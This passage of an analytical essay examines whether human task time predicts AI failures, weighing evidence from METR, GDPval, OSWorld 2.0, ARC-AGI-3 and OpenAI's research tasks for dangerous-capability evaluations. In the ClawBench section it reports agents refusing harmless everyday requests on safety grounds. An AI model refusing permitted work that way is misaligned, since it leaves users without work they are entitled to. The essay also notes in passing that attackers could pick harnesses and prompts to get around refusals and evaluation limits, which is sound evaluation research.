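The new number, d, measures how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. If d is close to zero, a strong model is hardly more likely to pass than a weak one.

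Liu and colleagues estimated how difficult tasks are for AI models, using METR's original 170 tasks together with tasks from four other benchmarks. On METR's tasks, difficulty for AI models rose linearly with the logarithm of human completion time, with an R² of 0.81. Each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to about 2.26 times as much human time. The difficulty ranking was stable when they deleted 70% of the results and fitted the rest again, with a correlation of more than 0.94 between the new and original rankings.

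This figure agrees closely with the R² that Kwa and colleagues reported, but it isn't independent confirmation, because both rely on the same tasks and human times. It does show that the relationship isn't an artefact of averaging success rates over models. It also covers the same very wide range of task lengths, so the narrow-band problem applies to it too.

The more independent evidence comes from benchmarks outside METR's collection. Liu and colleagues used the line fitted on METR's tasks to predict human times for these benchmarks. One of them, SWE-bench Verified, consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects, which annotators sorted into four time bands from under 15 minutes to over four hours. The median predicted time rose from each band to the next. This evidence depends on the bands being accurate. A critic of METR objected in a comment at Transformer that many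 human times in other benchmarks are annotators' guesses, and that AI companies train their models heavily on this type of test.

The other check used Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges from professional hacking competitions. The human time for each challenge is how long the first successful team took. About 92% of the predictions were between half and twice the recorded time, but the R² was only 0.45. This could be because most of the tasks took people similar amounts of time, since a narrow range of times lowers R² even when the predictions are close.

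Liu and colleagues excluded Cybench tasks that no model had solved. This was reasonable, because when every model fails a task, the results show that it is hard for models but not how hard. However, inability arguments are about these tasks. The check found that human time and model difficulty agree moderately well on tasks some model can solve, but it did not test whether they agree on tasks no model can solve.

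### Guessed times on the longest tasks

Critics often object that METR has few human completion times, especially for the tasks where they matter most. METR replied in January 2026 that this hardly affects its main result, the rate at which time horizons grow. Its tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length, so even errors that grow with length would barely change the doubling time. METR conceded that systematic errors in its estimates for long tasks could lead it to misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025.

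That is a good defence of the trend. But it doesn't help an evaluator who wants to know whether a 16-hour task is harder for a model than an eight-hour one, because the two times differ by only a factor of two.

METR compared expert estimates with timings of successful attempts on tasks that had both. About 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of METR's best figure for the true length, so a task estimated at eight hours could easily take two hours or 32. METR also noted that the estimates for its longest tasks are probably too high, because overestimated tasks are more likely to end up at the top of the list. This would inflate the horizons of the strongest models. METR's rough correction for noise lowered Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of about 12 hours by 25–40%, though METR cautioned against putting much weight on these numbers.

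These errors have mixed implications for premise 2. Part of the scatter around the trend comes from errors in the human times rather than real differences between human and model difficulty. Under the assumptions behind the table above, errors of the size METR found would account for about two fifths of the scatter among tasks with estimated times, so perfect human times would predict model difficulty better than METR's do. But for threat tasks, evaluators have only expert estimates, which may be no more accurate than those for software.

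Zhao reanalysed METR's public data in November 2026 and questioned whether anyone can remove the noise without knowing its source. Statisticians distinguish two kinds of measurement error. In classical error, the recorded value is the true value plus a random mistake, as when a contractor has a slow day. In Berkson error, the true value is the recorded value plus a random departure, as when someone records "eight hours" for every task in a group whose true times range from five to twelve. METR's data may well contain both. For example, METR rates all the RE-Bench tasks at eight hours, however long each one takes.

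METR corrects for noise in the human times by adding more noise, measuring how the results change, and extrapolating back to estimate the results without noise. Zhao showed that, for a related quantity, adding noise shifts the results in the same direction whichever kind of error the data contain, so the shift can't be used to identify the kind of error. If it is Berkson error, the method corrects for a distortion that doesn't exist. In Zhao's example, the overcorrection was between 5% and 10%. The same doubt may apply to METR's lower horizon for Opus 4.6.

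Zhao also compared tasks that had measured human times with tasks that had only estimates. The comparison used two curves, one for a model passing a task once and one for passing it twice in two attempts. If a model's risk of failing were the same for every minute of human time, two attempts at a task would be as risky as one attempt at a task twice as long, so the curves would be one doubling apart. A smaller gap means that the risk per minute rises as tasks get longer. The median gap was 0.66 doublings on all the Time Horizon 1.1 tasks, 0.78 on tasks with measured times and 0.98 on tasks with estimates, although not all the models could be included in each comparison. The confidence interval was entirely below one doubling for nine of the ten strongest models on all tasks, but for none of them on tasks with measured times alone.

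Estimated hours and timed hours may therefore not measure the same thing. Zhao suggests errors in human time and differences between the tasks as possible explanations but couldn't separate them. The work is a single-author preprint, and Zhao reports that AI assistants did much of the mathematics and drafting. It also rests on assumptions that the data can't test.

Zhao's main argument doesn't depend on those numbers. METR's curve shows that success falls as human time rises, which could happen in at least two ways. A model might make mistakes as it goes along, so that longer tasks give it more chances to go wrong. Or tasks might differ in difficulty for reasons only loosely connected to length, with long tasks more often having the difficult features. The first explanation would support inability arguments better, because making any task longer would make it harder. Under the second, a model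 might easily do long tasks that lack the difficult features. Zhao shows that both can produce exactly the same curve. To tell them apart, researchers would have to test models on the same task at several lengths, which METR's data don't allow.

### The choice of tasks

METR says that, like most benchmark designers, it mostly builds tasks that models can't yet do but may be able to do within a year or two. It tries to make the tasks equally fair to people and models, but admits there may be selection bias.

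Designers looking for tasks that models can't do could make human time look like a better guide than it is. They would leave out the clerk's two-week search through the records, which a computer might do easily. That search would be an inversion when paired with almost any short task that models fail, so the more thoroughly designers remove such tasks, the stronger the correlation among the remaining ones will be. Threat tasks aren't filtered this way, and an attacker would choose the ones that suit the model.

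METR made the fewest tasks that would give acceptable error bars, one of the paper's authors said in response to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, a critique by someone who had helped write the tasks. METR has since said that the small number was originally fine but is becoming a problem as models improve.

A few tasks can now change a leading model's score substantially. When METR left out the tasks whose descriptions are public, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from about 12 hours to just over seven. Nearly all of the drop came from the five RE-Bench tasks that remain in the suite. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on two of these, while its predecessor had failed every attempt at one and half its attempts at the other. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on these tasks. METR's explanation was that Opus 4.6 is unusually good at optimisation problems,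 in which the solver keeps improving a measurable result. All five tasks have the same human time as many others in the suite, so human time alone would not have predicted which tasks the new model would start solving reliably.

The scoring may also favour models. Every task in the suite is scored automatically, and METR notes that AI companies train their models extensively on work that a computer can grade. In March 2026, according to its *Notes*, METR found that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. If success means work that a maintainer would accept, models are further behind people than the pass rates suggest. This could change which tasks are hardest for models only if the gap between passing a test and doing the job properly is wider for some kinds of task than for others.

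### SWE-Lancer, where price did not track success

The software result hardest to reconcile with premise 2 comes from SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of about 1,400 freelance programming jobs from Upwork that paid more than $1 million in total. METR reports that OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and how often a model succeeded at it. METR thinks price should be a decent proxy for the hours an engineer needs, and says it still doesn't know why the correlation is missing.

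Price may be a poor measure of hours. A client with a broken checkout page might pay a lot for a ten-minute repair, and freelancers who underbid each other might do a week's work for very little. In that case the result reflects the freelance market and has little bearing on human time. Alternatively, price may follow hours, and hours may not predict success on these jobs. That would be much more serious, because clients needed these jobs done, while METR's tasks came from people designing a test. Timing skilled engineers on a sample of the jobs would show which explanation is right.

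## Work outside software, and tasks that people find easy but models fail

Most of the evidence so far comes from programming. Threat tasks can also involve reading, writing, operating unfamiliar software, judging what somebody else needs and handling physical things. How long these tasks take people may be a much worse predictor of whether models fail them, and studies of such work disagree.

### Human time in other kinds of work

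In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied the time-horizon method to other fields, using nine existing benchmarks that include competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and computer tasks that depend on looking at the screen. For benchmarks that publish separate results for easier and harder tasks, METR estimated b, the slope of the success curve. If b was below 0.25 for more than half of the models, METR considered human time too weakly related to success for a time horizon to be meaningful.

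Human time clearly predicted model success on competitive programming, with a steeper slope than on METR's own software tasks. Video length was a much weaker predictor of success on questions about videos. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of the questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67% of those about videos of 30 minutes to an hour. At that rate of decline, it would still get half the questions right for a 16-hour video. METR suspects that a question about a long video takes no more steps to answer than one about a short video. But METR had no timings of people answering the questions, and video length can differ from the time a person needs, because viewers can skip to the relevant part. Real timings might have predicted success better, so the result is a reason for caution about other substitutes for human time, such as the job prices in SWE-Lancer.

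On the science questions, human time seemed to predict success well for the older GPT-4 Turbo but poorly for the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. METR cautions that there were few questions and that their lengths varied little. Still, a strong model's last mistakes may come from faulty questions or odd gaps in its knowledge, which have little to do with length. If this pattern were general, it would matter for inability arguments, because evaluators make them about the strongest models. But on competitive programming and METR's own tasks, the slope relating success to human time was about the same for weak and strong models.

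METR's finding that visual computer use was 40 to 100 times behind software doesn't test premise 2. METR had only each model's overall score on the computer-use benchmarks, so it assumed that b was 0.6, as in software, and calculated the horizon from that. The figure shows how far behind agents were in 2025, but not whether human time predicts which computer tasks they fail.

In office work, models did do worse on tasks that take people longer, according to *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI researchers. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into test tasks covering 44 occupations. Other professionals then compared the models' work with a human expert's, without being told which was which. Models won most often on tasks that take people up to two hours, and their win rate fell steadily as tasks got longer. The professionals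 reported the times themselves, and reviewers checked them.

However, an inability argument depends on whether a model's work is usable, and a model can lose to an expert and still produce usable work. When Patwardhan and colleagues had other professionals review GPT-5's losses, the most common verdict was that the work was acceptable but not as good. The reviewers judged only about 29% of the losses bad or catastrophic. A falling win rate may therefore mean that experts pull further ahead when a job gives them more time, even if the model's work stays usable.

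The largest study of work outside software, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), found that the time a task takes people hardly predicts whether models fail it. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues drew more than 6,000 tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation. They wrote about 12,000 concrete examples, gave each to five of 41 models, and asked experienced workers whether a manager would accept the answer without edits. The workers accepted 60% of the answers. Acceptance fell by only about 6.6 percentage points for each tenfold increase in human time, and the drop was not statistically significant in 11 of 22 groups of occupations.

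In the notation used here, b is about 0.08 for these tasks, far below METR's cut-off of 0.25. Mertens and colleagues refitted METR's software data in the same way and got a slope four times as steep, about 0.33. (That is lower than METR's own 0.6, probably because they fitted one curve to many models of different ability, which flattens it.)

Most inability arguments would fail with a slope this flat. A model that passes 60% of one-hour tasks should pass about 20% of eight-hour tasks if b is 0.6, but about 54% if b is 0.08. With the flatter slope, an evaluator could infer a 1% success rate on eight-hour tasks only if the model passed at most about 1.3% of one-hour tasks, compared with 6% at the software slope. The one-hour proxies would be barely easier for the model than the threat task, so they would provide almost no margin of safety.

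There are good reasons to doubt that the slope is so flat for threat tasks. Mertens and colleagues put all the necessary information into the prompt and asked for no more than 700 words. A report that takes a person eight hours, seven of them spent gathering facts, is no longer an eight-hour task once the prompt contains the facts. The workers also judged only the finished text, so some may have accepted answers that looked right but would have failed in use. Random mistakes of this kind flatten the curve.

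Mertens and colleagues checked whether errors in the reported times could explain the difference from METR. The typical report would have to be wrong by a factor of about 5.5, which they consider implausible. They think it matters more that METR's tasks, unlike theirs, mostly have definite right answers. Their results by occupation fit this explanation, because the slope for computing and mathematical jobs was nearly as flat as the slope for all jobs together. The difference therefore seems to come more from the type of test than from the field.

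If that is right, the slope for a threat task depends on how the attacker uses the model. An agent that carries out a long attack on its own must get many steps right and either succeeds or fails, as on METR's tasks. A person who asks a chatbot for a page of advice at a time is closer to the situation that Mertens and colleagues studied, where tasks that take people longer may be hardly any harder for the model.

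### Computer tasks in OSWorld 2.0

XLANG Lab and its collaborators have since published *OSWorld 2.0*, whose results can test what METR had to assume about computer use. It contains 108 jobs with a median human time of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim by following a guide, finding receipts in an email account, checking them against bank records, and reacting to a message that changes the rules halfway through.

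The benchmark's annotators estimated how long each job would take a skilled person. XLANG Lab counted a job as easy for people if it took under 30 minutes and hard if it took over two hours. It counted a job as hard for agents if five models averaged less than 30% of the available points, and easy if they averaged more than 70%.

| Estimated human time | Hard for agents | Medium or easy for agents |
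|---|---|---|
| Over 2 hours | 76.3% | 23.7% |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 57.4% | 42.6% |
| Under 30 minutes | 44.4% | 55.6% |

The time a job takes people predicts agents' results on average, since the share of hard jobs falls in each row. Completion rates show the same trend. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed between 20% and 24% of jobs that take people less than 45 minutes. None of the models that XLANG Lab compared by job length completed a job that takes people longer than 163 minutes.

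But jobs of under 30 minutes were often hard too, and agents found only 11.1% of them easy. If we pick one of these short jobs and one job of over two hours at random, then at least one time in ten the short job will be hard for agents and the long one won't. If an evaluator chose a hard short job as a proxy and agents failed it, there would still be about a 24% chance that a randomly chosen long job was not hard for them.

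These figures rest on very few short jobs. If XLANG Lab classified all 108 jobs, the percentages work out only if nine took under 30 minutes, four of which were hard for agents. With so few, the true share among similar jobs could be anywhere from about 14% to 79% (a 95% confidence interval). The pattern is plausible, but 44.4% is too imprecise to use as an estimate of how often agents fail easy tasks.

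The failures on the short jobs are more informative than the percentage. In a travel-booking job, the agent has to close an advertisement that drifts across the screen, which a person does without thinking. The agent takes a screenshot and reasons about it correctly, but the close button has moved by the time it clicks. Agents also struggled to check edited images and videos visually. Neither difficulty has much to do with how long the job takes, and both would affect a whole class of tasks.

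### Moravec's paradox and errors on easy questions

Computer scientists noticed this pattern long before language models. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but very hard to give them a one-year-old's ability to perceive things and move around. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that perception and movement feel effortless because they evolved over hundreds of millions of years and our brains do them so well, while abstract reasoning feels hard because it is recent and we are bad at it.

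If Moravec is right, human effort mostly reflects how well evolution prepared people for a task, rather than how difficult the task is in general. Human time should then work best for comparing two recently invented tasks, such as two programming problems, and worst for comparing one of these with a task of seeing or moving. The results fit this well. Moravec's view also implies that an inexpensive everyday task can be a poor proxy, because everyday tasks use the abilities that evolution improved most.

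Chess is the classic example. Epoch AI reports that Tamay Besiroglu applied the time-horizon method to chess and found that the computers of the early 1990s would have had horizons of hours or days. The conversion from chess ratings to human time is speculative, but those computers certainly played better than nearly everyone alive, even though they could not physically move the pieces.

Language models also fail in a second, less systematic way. In the *Nature* paper *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on questions graded by their difficulty for people, such as additions graded by the number of carries. The models got fewer questions right as difficulty rose, roughly following the human order, but they weren't reliably correct even on the easiest questions. Larger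 models and models with more training in following instructions improved mostly on the harder questions. They also declined fewer questions and so gave more wrong answers.

Those models are now several generations old, and today's models make far fewer mistakes of that kind, though some remain, such as Claude Opus 4.6's occasional failures on METR's trivial tasks. These slips are less of a problem for an inability argument than the drifting advertisement is. An evaluator can detect occasional slips by running many different proxies, because the model will pass most of them. But if the model lacks an ability that all the proxies require, it will fail every one, and the evaluator will wrongly take this as strong evidence of inability.

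### ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation builds benchmarks around tasks that people find easy but models fail. Its *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes every version as "easy for humans, hard for AI". Because the tasks are selected this way, the benchmarks can show that such tasks exist and how long models keep failing them, but not how common they are. METR's task collection may have the opposite bias and underrepresent such tasks.

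The latest version, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), appeared in March 2026 and consists of small turn-based games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player gets no instructions, doesn't know the goal and has to learn what the controls do by trying them. The designers left out words, numbers and cultural symbols so that prior knowledge would help little. Each game has at least six levels, starting with an easy tutorial. Most games take a person a few minutes.

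The foundation reported that people could solve 100% of the games and that the leading AI systems scored below 1%. Claude Opus 4.6, whose time horizon on METR's software tasks was about 12 hours, had the best score, at 0.5%. Part of the gap between people and models comes from how the foundation defined success for each.

According to *VISTA* (2026), the foundation recruited 486 members of the public and gave each game to ten of them, with at most 30 minutes per game. It kept a game if at least two of the ten finished every level, so a game described as solvable by people may be one that eight out of ten didn't finish. The games are short, but some of them aren't easy when difficulty is measured by the share of people who succeed.

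According to *Schema* (2026), a model's score gives more weight to later levels and compares the number of actions the model took with a human baseline, so it is not the share of games the model solved. The penalty for exceeding the baseline is quadratic, so a model that takes twice as many actions gets a quarter of the credit for that level. The baseline is the median number of actions among people who completed the level, which leaves out everyone who got stuck. OpenAI estimated from the published game logs that the average human tester would score about 48%.

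#### Six months of scores

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%, which puzzled OpenAI because, by its own account, the same model had solved a long-standing open problem in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work the game out again each turn. The harness also deleted the oldest moves once the record of the game passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used a summary instead of deleting old moves, the model's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced a sixth as much output.

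OpenAI has an interest in blaming the harness, but ARC Prize later measured a similar effect itself. Its September report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gives results for the next model on two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that a model saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's reasoning and summarises long records, as OpenAI's own products do.

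| Model | Harness | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Standard | Semi-private | 0.43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | Semi-private | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | Public | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's settings | Public | 38.3% |
| Average human tester (estimate) | None | Public | 48% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard | Semi-private | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | Semi-private | 99.9% |

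Both the model and the harness made a large difference to the score. The 99.9% figure circulated widely alongside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, and TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two came from different harnesses. But on the Standard harness alone, the score rose from 7.8% with one model to 62.7% with the next, so better harnesses explain less than half of the increase.

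The first lesson for inability arguments is that an inversion can disappear quickly. An evaluator using these games as proxies in March 2026 would have seen every model fail completely, but by September a model was outplaying the average tester. The earlier scores, 0.43% and 0.18%, gave no useful trend to extrapolate. METR, by contrast, could project its software horizons six months ahead because they had been growing steadily for years.

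The second lesson is that the harness causes some failures. A person who forgot every plan after each move would also play badly. When OpenAI let GPT-5.6 Sol remember its plans, the model scored within ten points of the estimated average tester, so the real inversion in July was much smaller than it appeared from the official score. ARC Prize argues that the Standard harness allows a fair comparison between companies and that a truly general AI should be able to succeed with it. That is a sensible way to compare models, but an inability argument is about what an attacker could achieve, and an attacker would use whichever harness works best.

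On the Standard harness, Astra scored higher with no reasoning effort (35.2%) than with low reasoning effort (17.5%). Perhaps a model that does no private reasoning puts more of its thinking into its notes, which this harness keeps. An evaluator who had tried only the low setting on this harness might have concluded that the model was far from mastering the games, though it could solve almost all of them with the Provider Adapter.

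### Why models fail at easy things

Models sometimes fail easy tasks for reasons other than a lack of ability. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 153 everyday online jobs, such as booking appointments, making purchases and applying for work. A human annotator completed all of them, while the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed 33.3% and GPT-5.4 completed 6.5%. The researchers blocked the final click so that no real order went through. They found from the records that websites' defences against bots had often stopped the agents. Agents also refused harmless requests on safety grounds, or stopped just before the last step. A refusal or a blocked page doesn't show that a model couldn't have done the job, and an attacker may be able to get around both.

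Other failures go away with a better prompt. More than half of the PDF files that GPT-5 made for GDPval contained black squares, which any office worker would have spotted at a glance. When Patwardhan and colleagues told the model to convert its files to images and look at them before submitting, the black squares disappeared, and the share of work it inspected this way rose from 15% to 97%. The model could already see the errors but usually didn't check. The share of its slide presentations with serious formatting mistakes fell only from 86% to 64%.

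Researchers have proposed four main causes for the remaining failures: poor perception, training on tasks that a computer can check, very wide recall, and missing context.

#### Perception

In 2025, poor visual perception was an obvious but incomplete explanation for agents' trouble with computers. According to METR, the developers of the original OSWorld benchmark traced 75% of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. But METR also noted that agents were about as far behind on WebArena, where they can read a web page's underlying text instead of having to find things in an image.

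Models have become much better at clicking since then. In 2025, the best system scored a little over 40% on the original OSWorld, compared with about 72% for people. By mid-2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had scored 83.5% on a corrected version. XLANG Lab reports that on the longer jobs in OSWorld 2.0, agents carry out individual clicks and commands well, but fail because they lose track of instructions, miss messages that arrive while they are working and don't check the result. The remaining perceptual problems are mainly with timing and with judging by eye whether a drawing or video is right. GPT-5.5 did better than Claude Opus 4.7 on visual precision but worse on knowing when to stop and ask the user, so one model's failures aren't a safe guide to another's.

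The evidence from ARC-AGI-3 is less clear. *ARC-AGI-3* says the designers wanted the difficulty to lie in reasoning and made the games turn-based so that quick reflexes wouldn't matter. But *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that an agent's performance depends on perception, not planning. Its agent cleared 143 of the 183 public levels in one run, typically using 77% as many actions as the human baseline on the levels it cleared. ARC Prize saw the same all-or-nothing pattern in other strong systems, which play about as efficiently as people once they understand how a game works.

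This suggests that planning isn't the bottleneck. But we can't tell from this pattern whether an agent fails to see what is on the board or sees it and can't work out the rules. People and models are also doing somewhat different tasks. People look at a coloured picture, while in the official test a model receives each screen as text, with a symbol for each of 4,096 cells. Few people would find the games easy in that form.

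#### Training on checkable tasks

AI companies train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and the training strengthens whatever led to success. This requires a reliable way to tell success from failure. METR observes that any task a computer can grade can become a training environment. *ARC-AGI-3* makes a stronger claim, that today's reasoning models can automate a field if they know enough about it and it gives exact feedback on whether an answer is correct.

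In METR's comparison, models had the longest time horizons on mathematics, programming and science questions, all of which have answers that a computer can check. Computer use fits this pattern less well. A program grades most of OSWorld's tasks, yet agents were still far behind on them, although they improved about as fast as in other fields. Checkable answers seem to help models improve in a field once companies train on it, but they don't determine how well models perform at first.

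The foundation thinks models mastered its earlier puzzles this way. Models did not master ARC-AGI-1, published in 2019, until 2024, although people needed only about 30 seconds per puzzle. Anyone can generate millions of similar puzzles, check the answers automatically and train a model on the successes. The foundation believes the companies did something like this, "either incidentally or intentionally". As evidence, it describes a Gemini 3 model that named the correct colours for the puzzles' numbers, though nobody had told it which colours they stood for.

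Training the same model with and without such tasks and comparing the weaknesses would settle the matter, but nobody has done this. If the explanation is right, a failure on a checkable proxy may last only until somebody builds a training environment for it. Developers who publish an inability argument would then have to show that the model's weakness has another cause, or repeat the test with every new model.

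#### Wide recall

People often spend much of their time on a task finding information, reading it and learning the background. Language models can skip most of this because they have read far more than any person. The simplest case is Epoch AI's example of searching through texts that people need days to read. Wide recall therefore mostly explains why models can do tasks that take people a long time. It also makes their failures on short tasks more misleading. If most people can't carry out a threat task because they lack rare knowledge, a model may supply that knowledge easily, even if it fails a proxy task that requires almost none.

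*ARC-AGI-3* goes further and claims that models can reason well only about subjects they know a lot about, whereas people can reason about anything. The games were meant to test this by making knowledge useless, and the March results seemed to support the claim. Astra's September score is hard to reconcile with it, at least for small games with fixed rules. ARC Prize says the games aren't as open-ended as the real world, so models may still depend on familiar knowledge in messier settings.

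#### Missing context

Most emails take less than an hour to write, and by 2025 the best models could do about half of METR's hour-long tasks. Epoch AI asked why people were still writing their own emails. It looked at some that its staff had received and found that an AI system usually lacked necessary information, such as whether the recipient wanted the job on offer, when they were free, or what they had said in an earlier conversation. The emails were quick to write because the people writing them already had this information, just as the maintainers METR timed already knew their own project.

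In an experiment for GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues cut the task instructions to 42% of their original length, removing details such as where to find particular data and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 then did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. People might also do worse with shorter instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that context matters more to models than to people. OSWorld 2.0 is a harder test of the same ability, because agents have to find the missing facts somewhere on the computer. They scored lowest on the jobs that required this kind of search, such as finding an employee number in an old report.

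Whether a model fails for lack of context depends on who is using it. An expert attacker can write long, precise instructions, and the model may then do work that it failed in a test with vague ones. A novice often doesn't know which details are missing and can't supply them. Such a failure on a proxy task may be fair evidence of what the model would do for a novice, but very poor evidence of what it would do for an expert.

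## AI research tasks: length against the need for judgement

Developers track the automation of AI research as a dangerous capability because a model that speeds up research lets its developer build more capable models sooner, with less time each round to check that the new model is safe. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI helping to build its own successors), Anthropic has set its threshold at AI that fits two years of research progress into one, and it plans to have made its models harder to steal by the time AI reaches that threshold.

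In its report on RE-Bench, METR made an inability argument for AI research, reasoning that agents probably can't automate experts' work if they do much worse than the experts in the same conditions. RE-Bench consists of seven research problems, which also supplied the eight-hour tasks in METR's original software data. METR compared 71 attempts by 61 experts with attempts by agents built on o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All the agents beat the experts when both had two hours, but the experts gained more from extra time, so length looked like the agents' main weakness. However, every RE-Bench problem ends in a score that a computer can calculate. Choosing which experiment to run or deciding whether a result means anything has no such score, and an experienced researcher may do either in minutes.

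### METR's longer tasks and judgement tasks

In November 2026, METR tested models on long tasks and on tasks that call for judgement. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues extended the time-horizon suite, which previously had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and added the judgement tasks.

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it argued that a time horizon below 20 hours was too short for a tenfold acceleration of AI research. A working week is about twice that, so the argument no longer applies to the best models.

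The "week" figure is much less certain than the trend. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the added tasks as "estimated" to take people far longer than the old ones, so METR apparently did not time people on all of them. If the new estimates are as rough as those for the earlier suite, a task rated at 40 hours could take people 10 hours or 160.

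ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's results while allowing for uncertainty in how long tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed much more. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler also points out that METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people. The public data can't rule out this bias, which could change the doubling time too.

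Models did worse on the judgement tasks. In one, they designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. In the other, they scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Accounts of the first task differ. Newsroom America, summarising MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Faisal writes that no model cleared the bar. These statements are compatible if a design can meet the bar without being useful and the best models have only just reached it. If so, the models' designs improved a lot in a year, but METR still wouldn't use any of them.

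Models that finish week-long tasks are worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, even though scoring an argument presumably takes a person much less than a week. This looks like an inversion of human difficulty, but doing worse than people is a weaker result than failing, and it depends on what METR counted as a correct score. If the standard was agreement with human judges, people had an advantage from the start.

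### Success on OpenAI's own research tasks

Two days before METR's update, OpenAI published *Research acceleration* (2026), which estimates how often the company's coding agents succeeded at real research tasks that its researchers gave them.

| Estimated human time | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Nobody timed people on these tasks. OpenAI described its method in an earlier report from September, also called *Research acceleration* (2026). An AI agent classified each task as a success or a failure, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need, leaving out those with uncertain outcomes. OpenAI updated the method for November, but the success rates and human times are still self-reported estimates.

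In the September data, more than half of the successful 4–8 hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. The November figures seem to use a stricter standard, since TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* describes them as counting tasks that agents completed without human intervention.

Success also varied greatly with the kind of work. The next table combines OpenAI's figures with others from its study, reported by TechRadar and by the Russian technology site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The categories vary in breadth and may overlap. TechRadar also reports that agents did considerably worse at launching training runs than at monitoring them.

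| Kind of work | Estimated success |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |

| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing inference code, which runs finished models | 25% |

### Which predicts failure better

Human time predicted success on OpenAI's tasks about as strongly as on METR's. Doubling the time from the 2–4 hour band to the 4–8 hour band lowered the log odds of success by 0.69 in March and 0.46 in October. These are rough values of b, which is about 0.6 for METR's software tasks. Real research tasks therefore get harder for models as they take people longer, unlike the office tasks that Mertens and colleagues studied, where b was only 0.08.

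The kind of work made a much bigger difference than the length of the task. The odds of success were 11 times higher for monitoring training runs than for writing inference code. At October's slope, a task would have to take people nearly 40 times as long for its odds to fall by a factor of 11.

But human time could explain some or even all of this difference. If a typical monitoring job takes ten minutes and a typical piece of inference code takes six hours, the two differ by a factor of 36, which is almost enough to explain all of it. Comparing success rates for each kind of work within a single band of human time would show how much the kind of work matters by itself.

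Communication ranks above inference code in the table, the reverse of what we would expect if clear feedback separated the tasks models can do from those they can't. A computer can check whether inference code runs, how fast it is and whether its output is right, but there is no automatic test for whether a message was helpful. The success criterion may explain part of this, since a reader may accept a merely adequate message, while a faulty server breaks. Inference code may also be so hard that being easy to check doesn't make up for it.

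The study contains little evidence on judgement, because researchers seldom delegated it. In the September data, high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. Leaving out tasks with uncertain outcomes probably removed more judgement-heavy work, because success is hardest to determine for that kind of work.

The researchers' own opinions fill some of this gap. According to the iXBT article, OpenAI's staff thought AI was still worse than they were at choosing promising research directions and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. They also said people came up with most of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher was confident of being better than AI at judging which ideas deserve attention, but not that this would last.

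Epoch AI found a similar divide in benchmark trends. Progress sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, but Epoch AI warned that it may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. Overall, the evidence suggests that both a task's length and its need for judgement predict failure. Whether a computer can check the answer is a less reliable guide, since OpenAI's agents failed most often at some of the most checkable work.

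### Naam's argument that benchmarks overstate real work

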